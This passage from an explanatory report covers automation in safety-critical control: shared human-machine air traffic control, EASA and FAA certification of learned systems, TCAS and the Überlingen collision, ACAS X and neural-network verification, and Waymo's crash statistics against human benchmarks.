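No trial results for ARGOS appear to be public. The nearest evidence is *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology in which Maastricht controllers shared a simulated sector with an automated controller. In the first experiment, the controllers chose which flights to hand over and mostly ignored the software's suggestions. Most rejected dividing the work by area, with the machine running one sector and the human the next. They preferred to divide it by how the flights interact, which a later experiment found slightly more efficient than dividing it by traffic flow. Controllers disagreed about moderately difficult flights but reliably identified the very easy and very hard ones, which is encouraging for a system that would start with the very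 easy ones.

De Rooij also found that the machine needs the same instructions and knowledge of local agreements as the humans. Otherwise, their actions create conflicts between flights the machine controls and flights the humans control.

ARGOS is still in development. In May 2026 EUROCONTROL (2026) was looking for a programmer to work on its interface, and in November Ortutay and Funk reported that the organisation was testing a system, which they did not name. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that in a German research project's validation exercises, controllers working with a "digital controller" safely handled up to 125% of a sector's declared capacity. This suggests that one person can manage more traffic with the software, but it doesn't measure how often the software makes a dangerous mistake.

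### What makes the job hard

Controllers have to allow for large errors in predicted rates of descent. For the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in London's airspace, the standard performance model's prediction is off by an average of 1,009 feet per minute. Bluebird's model reduces the average error to 566 feet per minute. If an error of that size lasted two minutes, the aircraft would be more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the required vertical separation. Thunderstorms add to the difficulty because several pilots may ask to turn away at once, when there is less usable airspace.

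Rare events are a particular problem for learned systems. An emergency that happens once in ten million flights would appear about twice in Bluebird's 20 million records, far too rarely to learn from. In a sudden loss of cabin pressure, for example, the pilots may dive through heights that other aircraft occupy before they speak to anyone. Pepper and colleagues can simulate this kind of emergency, as well as a radio failure or an intruder in the airspace, but for now somebody has to set each one up by hand, so the agents would practise only the emergencies that somebody thought of.

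Controllers mostly talk to pilots by radio. They listen to the pilot repeat each instruction, catch mistakes and notice when a crew sounds confused. Bluebird's agents send instructions through a software interface instead. ARGOS relies on text, which reduces misunderstandings, but the SESAR Joint Undertaking notes that controllers and pilots use only the simplest data-link messages day to day. Pilots in an emergency will probably speak, so even a text-based system would need a person or very good speech recognition to monitor the frequency.

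If the software fails, the human controller must take over all its aircraft at once. Suppose ARGOS controls 12 of the 20 aircraft in a sector and a human controls the other 8. The human has 28 pairs of aircraft to keep apart (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If ARGOS stops, the human has 190 (20 × 19 ÷ 2), though most of these pairs will be far apart. The human will also have paid the least attention to the 12 aircraft ARGOS was controlling. EUROCONTROL acknowledged in its 2019 strategy that controllers would be "barely in the loop" for simple traffic, but claimed that ARGOS could bring them back when necessary. That claim needs a test in which the software fails without warning in a busy sector.

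This is also why the college's strict idea of safety matters so much. If every instruction leaves the aircraft safe with no further action, a controller who takes over has some minutes to work out the traffic situation. Hawk's remaining weakness would do the most harm in a handover, because when the software relies on a turn it planned to order 40 seconds later, the controller has to discover that plan at once.

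Controllers have reason to ask what job such automation would leave them. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, complains that successive European plans have given them roles ranging from team member to none at all. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* describes stages in which the human first chooses among options, then approves or improves the machine's solution, and finally decides which aircraft the machine should guide.

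### How regulators would certify a learned controller

Regulators ask developers of ordinary flight software to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to test that code thoroughly, rather than to show how often it fails. Developers cannot trace requirements this way in a trained network.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, for example by pointing out a conflict or suggesting a solution. Level 2 is "human-AI teaming", in which the AI also carries out decisions while a person directs it or works alongside it. Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the person may be at a distance or "not present during the operation". SMART would be at Level 1. ARGOS could count as Level 2 or 3 when it handles simple flights, depending on how closely the controller has to follow them.

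EASA's substitute for tracing code is "learning assurance", which requires evidence at every step from data to finished model. For a network that predicts rates of descent, the developer first writes down what it must do, including the aircraft types, heights and weather it must cover and the largest acceptable error. The developer then shows that the data are accurate and cover all those conditions, and sets some aside for testing. After fixing the type of network, the training method and the measures of success, the developer trains the model and tests it on the data set aside. The developer checks the model again once it runs on its real hardware, because engineers often compress a network to fit and this can change its output. Finally, the developer tests the whole system against the original requirements, and someone independent reviews the data and the training.

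This approach is sensible, but it depends heavily on the second step, because people can only check the data for conditions they have listed. Regulators also have not set a threshold for how closely simulations must match real flights. Pepper and colleagues compared simulated with real descents of the 737-800 and found that the two sets of descent times differed by about 32 seconds on one statistical measure, but without a threshold they could not say whether that was acceptable.

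AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for three months of comment in November 2025. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and would translate the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation terms. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* adds that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

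Level 3 appears only in separate draft guidance, Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper. The draft also extends to reinforcement learning and to "symbolic AI", meaning systems built on explicit rules and logic, so it could cover Hawk as well as Bluebird's learned agents. It was still a proposal when EASA (2026) summarised its work for Asian and Pacific regulators in September.

The FAA has moved more cautiously than EASA, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, sets out seven principles but no approval process as detailed as EASA's. One principle separates "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The evidence for a frozen system stays valid until someone retrains it, but a system that changes every night would need its evidence renewed every night. Another principle, according to The Air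 Current, is to treat AI as a tool, not a human. In practice, this keeps responsibility with the people and companies who build and use it.

The FAA also acknowledged that the industry has no agreed method for showing that AI is safe, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The FAA gave no dates for solving this. EASA's roadmap, by contrast, gives an expected date of around 2050 for fully autonomous airliners, according to Weitering (2024) in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*.

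More recent American documents do not fill this gap. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report from June, reviews current methods of checking such systems and finds that it is still uncertain how to certify them confidently. In August, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a policy on AI used by its own staff and agencies. That policy may matter more for air traffic control than rules for aircraft makers do, because the FAA runs the US system. If the FAA bought software to separate aircraft, it would be the customer, the operator and the safety authority.

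### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Regulators limit how often an aircraft system may fail according to how severe the consequences could be. A catastrophic failure, which would typically destroy the aircraft, may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. Testers would have to run a system without a failure for about three times the target interval, or three billion hours in this case, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

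| Worst effect of a failure | Limit | Failure-free flight hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion |

These limits apply to equipment on aircraft. For collisions between aircraft en route, ICAO uses a target of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours for each dimension in which controllers separate aircraft. This target is a little looser but leads to the same difficulty.

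Suppose that Maastricht handed all its traffic to a learned controller, and that each flight spent 20 minutes in its airspace. The 1.83 million flights of 2025 would provide about 610,000 flight hours a year. Meeting the billion-hour standard by experience alone would take about 4,900 years without a single failure, and ICAO's target nearly 1,000. One failure along the way would raise the three billion hours to about 4.7 billion. (Makers of driverless cars face the same arithmetic when they count crash-free miles, but human drivers crash often enough to make the numbers manageable.)

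Simulation could produce three billion flight hours in under six months, but the result would hold only for the simulated world. At 50 times normal speed, a sector with 15 aircraft produces 750 flight hours every hour, and a large company could afford to run a thousand copies at once. If some combination of events that nobody programmed causes a collision once in 100 million real flight hours, that collision will never occur in the simulator. The agent could then complete all three billion hours without a collision and still be ten times as dangerous as the limit allows.

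Engineers therefore try to reach such figures by combining parts they can test. For example, if an agent gives a dangerous instruction once in 10,000 flight hours, and a runtime monitor misses one in every 100,000 dangerous instructions, the combined system would fail once in a billion hours. Testers could confirm the first figure in about 30,000 hours, and the second by feeding the monitor 300,000 dangerous instructions. The monitor would have to be part of the ground system, because TCAS does not count towards the target.

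As with SMART's three groups of reviewers, the multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. If one in every thousand of the agent's dangerous instructions came from a radar error that also misled the monitor, those shared failures alone would occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as the limit allows. Testing the parts separately would not reveal this, and testing them together would take tens of millions of hours. Researchers have managed mathematical proofs about some small neural networks, but such proofs would not help if the radar data going into the network were wrong. The case for safety would depend largely on engineers' ability to find what the two parts have in common, such as a radar feed, a map or a mistaken assumption about how pilots behave.

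## Collision avoidance, where the machine outranks the controller

Airliners already carry an automatic system, TCAS, whose orders override a controller's. If TCAS orders a climb and the controller orders a descent, the pilots must climb. Once they report that they are following TCAS, the controller must stop giving them instructions meant to keep them apart from other aircraft.

Two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led US authorities to require such a system on large aircraft, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. TCAS II, the version that issues orders, has been compulsory on certain commercial aircraft since 1993. But international rules did not make clear what a crew should do if TCAS and the controller gave conflicting orders, and this was resolved only after another collision.

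### How TCAS picks a climb or a descent

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their identity and altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, which TCAS divides by the closing speed. If two aircraft are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots, they will meet in 6 ÷ 800 = 0.0075 hours, or 27 seconds. At cruising height, that is soon enough for TCAS to give an order.

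The formula works badly when aircraft drift together slowly. If they are half a mile apart and closing at 30 knots, it gives 60 seconds, which seems safe, but a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also alerts when another aircraft comes within a minimum distance.

Pilots usually get a "traffic advisory" first, which helps them look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre on that alone. The order itself is called a "resolution advisory", and pilots train to obey it immediately. TCAS orders are always vertical, partly because airliners can generally change height more readily than direction.

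TCAS selects a direction, up or down, before it selects a rate. In the example above, suppose both aircraft are level and the other one is 100 feet higher. TCAS allows the pilots five seconds to respond, which leaves 22 seconds. At 1,500 feet per minute, a climb would end roughly 450 feet above the other aircraft and a descent roughly 650 feet below it, so TCAS selects down. It then selects the gentlest order that leaves a large enough gap. If the minimum is 400 feet, as in an illustration by Katz and colleagues, "do not climb" is too weak because it leaves only 100 feet. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute is enough, so TCAS does not order a descent at 2,500.

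When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units must choose opposite directions. The unit with the lower transponder address number chooses first and sends the other a message. If it has chosen down, the message is "do not descend", and the other unit must choose an upward order.

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision about 8-fold if only one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews obey its instructions.

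### Überlingen and the rule that followed

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

Within seconds of the order to climb, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). He repeated the instruction 14 seconds later. On the cockpit recording, one pilot points out that TCAS says "climb", and another answers that the controller "is guiding us down". The Tupolev descended. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. BFU's *Investigation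 Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, puts the death toll at 71, everyone on both aircraft.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would have passed below the Boeing, which would have stayed level. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have passed above the Boeing as the Boeing descended. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. TCAS also contributed, in a sense, because its logic relied on crews following its instructions.

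The controller was watching two screens, and his telephones and part of his warning equipment were out of service, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*. The investigators directed most of their criticism at his employer, the Swiss company Skyguide, for its training and safety management. They also found that ambiguous ICAO rules on responding to TCAS had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. American crews already gave TCAS priority over the controller, and ICAO later adopted the same rule.

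A fixed ranking was needed, but it could have put the controller first. The argument for putting TCAS first is that it can act faster in the last half minute before a possible collision. TCAS can query a threatening aircraft every second and give both crews coordinated orders at the same time. A controller has to notice the conflict, think of a solution and explain it by radio to one crew at a time. The Überlingen controller also could not see what TCAS had ordered. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS orders to controllers automatically.

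Many pilots do not follow the rule. The Air Current reports FAA figures showing that 65% of pilots comply with orders to climb and 70% with orders to descend, and that compliance falls sharply near the ground. These rates could remove most of the benefit of cooperation. If each crew decides independently, both comply in about 46% of encounters, only one complies in 44%, and neither does in 10%. If a crew that ignores its order is treated as having no TCAS, the remaining risk is 0.46/62 + 0.44/8 + 0.10, or about one-sixth of the original, compared with 1/62 if both crews always comply.

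That is probably too pessimistic, since many pilots who ignore a TCAS order can see that the other aircraft is no threat, and more would presumably obey in a real emergency. But it may also understate the danger from crews who do the opposite of the order, as the Tupolev's did. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond effectively takes responsibility for the outcome.

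### ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs

TCAS produces more needless alerts as air traffic increases, and these weaken pilots' trust in it. Its designers found this hard to fix because its many rules interact, so changing one can affect safety elsewhere in ways that are difficult to predict. The FAA therefore began supporting development of a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in the early 2010s.

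ACAS X's designers described collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, which models a series of decisions under uncertainty. What happens next depends only on the present situation, the action taken and chance. Instead of writing rules for when to climb, the designers decided how bad each outcome would be and had a computer work out in advance the best instruction for every situation.

ACAS X bases its vertical orders on five quantities: the height difference between the two aircraft, each one's rate of climb or descent, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous order. It can issue 16 different orders or none, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). Its probability model of what may happen next includes random changes in the other aircraft's climb rate and late responses by pilots.

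The designers then assigned a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an order. Without the small penalties, the system would give orders at the slightest risk.

A method called dynamic programming finds the cheapest action by working backwards from the moment of collision. The cost of an action *a* in situation *s* is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

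Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ follows, and the last term is the cost of the best action in s′. The computer has already calculated that last term because it works backward from later moments to earlier ones.

Suppose, for example, that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an order carries a penalty of 1. The probabilities here are invented. Fifteen seconds before the aircraft would meet, the risk of collision is 2% without an order and 0.1% with an order to climb. Thirty seconds before, there is an 80% chance that the aircraft will drift safely apart without an order and a 20% chance that they will reach the dangerous situation at 15 seconds. Ordering a climb at 30 seconds would leave a 0.05% risk.

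| Time left | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of a climb order | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 1 + 0.1% × 1,000 = 2 | Climb |
| 30 seconds | 20% × 2 = 0.4 | 1 + 0.05% × 1,000 = 1.5 | Wait |

So the best plan is to wait at 30 seconds and order a climb at 15 if the danger remains. This gives up a little safety to avoid a needless order four times out of five. If the designers had set the penalty for an order at 30 instead of 1, the total penalty at 15 seconds would be 31 for climbing and 20 for waiting. The system would then wait, leaving a 2% risk of collision to avoid disturbing the pilots. The penalties reflect a judgement about safety and convenience, and the team spent 15 months adjusting the logic and testing the results.

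The computation can produce behaviour that looks strange at first. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the system gives no order just before an unavoidable collision, because neither a climb nor a descent would help and the computation still penalises giving an order. When an approaching aircraft is at almost the same height, the system also waits until it is clearer whether that aircraft will pass above or below.

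### Using the table in flight

The aircraft carries the finished table and only has to look up the costs, which takes very little computing. Its sensors don't give an exact position, so ACAS X works with several possible positions, each with a probability, and averages the costs over them.

Suppose the other aircraft has a 70% chance of being slightly above and a 30% chance of being slightly below. If it is above, the penalty is 8 for a climb and 2 for a descent. If it is below, the penalty is 2 for a climb and 6 for a descent. The average penalty is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 for a climb and 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 for a descent, so ACAS X orders a descent. TCAS instead works from a single best estimate.

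This shortcut leaves out the value of actions that would give the sensors a better view, because the computer calculated the table as if the position would be known exactly at every later step. The loss is probably small for a system that repeats the lookup every second.

ACAS X also adds some penalties during the flight. Close to the ground, a large penalty on descending keeps it from ordering a descent. Another penalty rules out any order that conflicts with a message from the other aircraft. These messages are the same as in TCAS, so an aircraft with ACAS X can coordinate with one that still has TCAS.

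### Testing for events that almost never happen

Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners now collide in the air about once in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so that is about one collision every nine years. Collisions are too rare for anyone to learn from accident records, within any reasonable time, whether ACAS X is safer than TCAS, so ACAS X's designers had to rely mostly on simulation.

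Researchers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. To generate realistic encounters, they fitted a statistical model to nine months of radar tracks from most of the continental United States. The model preserves links between quantities, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

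Even near-collisions are rare in such a model, so testers make dangerous encounters more common and correct for it afterwards. If they make a certain type of encounter 1,000 times as frequent as in reality, they count each near-collision of that type as one-thousandth of a near-collision.

An average can still hide a serious weakness. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for the most likely ways ACAS X could fail. The search uses reinforcement learning to train a program to make the safety system fail, and engineers can examine each failure it finds.

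*Adaptive Stress Testing* describes simulated comparisons in which ACAS X was considerably safer than TCAS and produced fewer alerts. ACAS X also reversed its orders less often and led to fewer encounters in which the aircraft crossed in height. This is a strong result, because designers can usually reduce alerts only by accepting more risk. However, both the table and the tests depend on models of how pilots and aircraft behave, and an error common to both could make ACAS X look better than it is.

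Flight tests provide a partial check. The team flew 279 scripted encounters, mainly to see whether the simulations were realistic, and then ran a nine-month operational trial across the United States. The trial led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software. RTCA, the US standards body for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and the FAA has since approved the standards for ACAS Xa, the airliner version.

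### ACAS Xu and proofs about neural networks

Many drones climb too slowly to avoid a collision by changing height alone, so ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, can also order turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists the seven quantities that determine a turn: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they are too close vertically, and the previous advice. ACAS Xu can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

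With 20 values for each of the six measured quantities and five for the previous advisory, a seven-dimensional table would cover 320 million situations and hold 1.6 billion scores. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. The prototype had 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values.

A network reproduces the table only approximately, so it might match the table at a million points and still advise a turn in the wrong direction somewhere between them. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can rule out such errors for a stated range of inputs.

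Each of the 300 artificial neurons in one of these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If we knew which neurons output zero, the rest would be ordinary linear algebra. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check separately. Reluplex first solves the linear equations while allowing some neurons' outputs to violate this rule. It then corrects those outputs one at a time, and considers the positive and zero cases separately only when the corrections don't work.

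Reluplex proves a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. One property was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Reluplex showed that no input in that range produced different advice, which testing could not do because it cannot check every input. It found a counterexample to another property, and some checks did not finish in the time allowed.

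Such proofs cover only the properties that were specified, and "always avoids a collision" was not among them. They also concern a single piece of advice, while an encounter involves a series, and turns that each look sensible could still lead to a collision. The proofs do not help if the sensors report the wrong position. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic, which could in principle make a proof invalid.

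The 2021 work on collision avoidance games analyzes the motion of the aircraft rather than the network. It treats the two aircraft as independent players and proves that, under stated assumptions about how they can move, the threatened aircraft has a strategy that prevents a collision. This result is closer to what passengers care about, but it does not prove that ACAS X's table always follows such a strategy.

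Later work has also tried to extend the method to other networks. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. For a driverless car's cameras, defining what to verify may be a bigger obstacle than network size. Engineers can translate "near and approaching from the left" into ranges of distance and angle, but they have no such definition of a pedestrian.

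The networks were a prototype, and drones can use ACAS Xu without them. Decision diagrams also save memory, by replacing the table with a branching series of yes-or-no tests, and may be easier for engineers to check.

### Why the orders stop near the ground

TCAS gives no orders below 1,100 feet above the ground when an aircraft is climbing, or below 900 feet when it is descending (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)). Designers chose these limits to reduce needless alerts near airports, where aircraft often fly close together. An order to climb shortly before landing also distracts the pilots and usually makes them abandon the approach.

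In January 2025, an airliner collided with an Army helicopter near Washington. The airliner's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but these limits prevented an order because the airliner was too low. ACAS Xa has the same limits. In simulations for the investigation, lowering them to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. Equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version still in development, reduced the risk by more than half without changing the airliner's limits. These figures do not show how many of the additional orders would be needless.

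The NTSB has asked the FAA to study lower limits for ACAS Xa and, if they prove safe, to require them on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS. A working group of the standards committee has been considering limits of 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure. For an aircraft descending at 760 feet per minute, lowering the approach limit from 900 feet to 500 feet would extend protection by about 32 seconds, so that it ends about 39 seconds before touchdown instead of 71.

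Rorie and Sadler (2026) of NASA put the proposal to 12 airline and business jet pilots in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*. All 12 wanted lower limits, as long as needless alerts did not increase drastically. The study could not test this key condition because every scenario involved a real threat. The organisers had also presented the exercise as a response to the Washington collision, which probably made the pilots more favourable to the change.

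The pilots raised a different problem that may be easier to fix. If an aircraft descends past the limit while an order is active, the order disappears, and pilots may think the danger is over. Since they are trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, they may then do nothing. The pilots recommended keeping an order active once it has begun, and making it clearer when TCAS can no longer give orders.

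The limits remain in force for now, but a compromise bill announced on 7 December 2026 would direct the FAA to plan for wider use of ACAS X, including at low altitude (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

### Why aviation accepted this delegation

It helped a great deal that the task was narrow. TCAS acts only in the last minute before a possible collision and chooses from a short list of simple manoeuvres. At cruising height, a needless order usually leads to a few hundred feet of unplanned climb or descent. ARGOS would handle whole flights, so it could go wrong in many more ways. The pilots also still fly the aircraft, even when a TCAS order overrides the controller's.

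ACAS X is harder to follow than TCAS because nobody can read a table of millions of numbers and see why it recommends a climb. But its designers wrote down the model and the penalties that produced those numbers. If a pilots' association thinks the system gives too many orders, it can argue for a higher penalty on each order, and engineers can recompute the table and measure the effect on safety. A network trained on controllers' decisions would have no such penalty to debate. This is one reason regulators could approve ACAS X while they are still working out how to certify learned components.

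Common rules matter more here than for most automation, since a good order to one crew can be deadly if the other crew follows different rules. US and European committees, which include manufacturers, airlines, regulators, and pilots' and controllers' unions, agree on the standards, which even specify the logic in computer code. The standards are slow to change, but they let two aircraft from different countries and manufacturers coordinate how to avoid each other within seconds.

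There are also decades of records on TCAS. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X gives an order, it automatically broadcasts the details, which regulators and researchers collect to look for faults. Those records showed where TCAS clashed with normal traffic patterns, and ACAS X's designers used them to remove many needless alerts.

New types of aircraft, such as air taxis and some drones, may have too few recorded flights to build a reliable model of encounters. Katz and colleagues say designers must then rely on expert judgement. A computer can produce an optimal table from those guesses as easily as from nine months of radar data, but there would be much less reason to let the resulting system overrule a controller.

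## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

Driverless taxis have a long operating record, unlike air taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Independent researchers also find a large reduction, but its size depends heavily on which human drivers they use for comparison. There is much less evidence about deaths or about other companies' cars.

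### How a robotaxi drives

A robotaxi repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street, and neural networks pick out vehicles, people and signals. The software places these on a detailed map and estimates how fast each one is moving.

It then predicts what each road user may do next. For example, it might give a cyclist approaching a parked van an 85% chance of steering around it and a 15% chance of stopping. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo uses both a fast and a slower kind of AI to make such predictions.

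Planning software compares possible paths and speeds, and picks one that obeys traffic law, makes progress and keeps clear of where other road users are likely to go. It has difficulty with hidden hazards. A row of cars outside a school may hide a child, so the software must either slow down for someone it has not detected or rely on braking hard if a child appears. If a sensor fails, the car usually makes a safe stop.

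### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

As with flight hours, if cars drive *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on their death rate is about 3/*n* per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. For the upper limit to be that low, driverless cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

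Waymo was about a week's driving short of 275 million miles at the end of June 2026, so it must have passed that distance in July. But the formula applies only if there have been no deaths, and at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to count this crash because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

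The US death rate used as the benchmark for driverless cars is uncertain too. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. That average includes freeways and country roads, but most of Waymo's miles are on city streets.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide a closer match. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. That is 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, with a fatal crash between two cars counted twice. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in that period with no fatal crash. At the human rate, it would have had about 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes, with about a one-in-three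 chance of none, so its record provided almost no evidence about deaths.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most one fatal crash only about 2% of the time, and at most two about 6% of the time. The evidence on deaths could therefore become fairly strong soon, although this depends on the human rate from 2021 to 2024 being right for Waymo's present routes. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

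### Waymo's figures by type of crash

Injuries are common enough to judge much sooner. The table compares the injury crashes Waymo reported through June 2026, regardless of fault, with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same miles. The 95% ranges allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human figures as exact, which makes little difference because those figures come from billions of miles.

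| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
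| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone fell by 95% (range 85% to 99%), which corresponds to about three crashes instead of 58. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle fell by 82%.

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo was in front in 13 and behind in two. Software can nearly eliminate the crashes a car would cause by running into someone, but it has less control over whether another driver hits the car from behind.

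Waymo's researchers published their latest peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary lists reductions of 96% for injury crashes at intersections, 92% for those involving pedestrians, and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The present figures are very close to these, although the mileage has since grown almost fivefold.

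### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data on passenger vehicles and leaves out freeway driving.

It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

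Waymo then weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the human rate for that mix of driving is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, which is a fairer figure to compare with Waymo's own crash rate.

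Finally, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that these make up 32% of all injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. Waymo does not make this adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

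Waymo's claimed crash reductions differ between cities mostly because the human benchmark differs. Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although its cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

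### What independent researchers found

Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that robotaxi companies must send to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They did this instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They judged 78% of the 736 crashes too minor to report. The rest included 64 driverless Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

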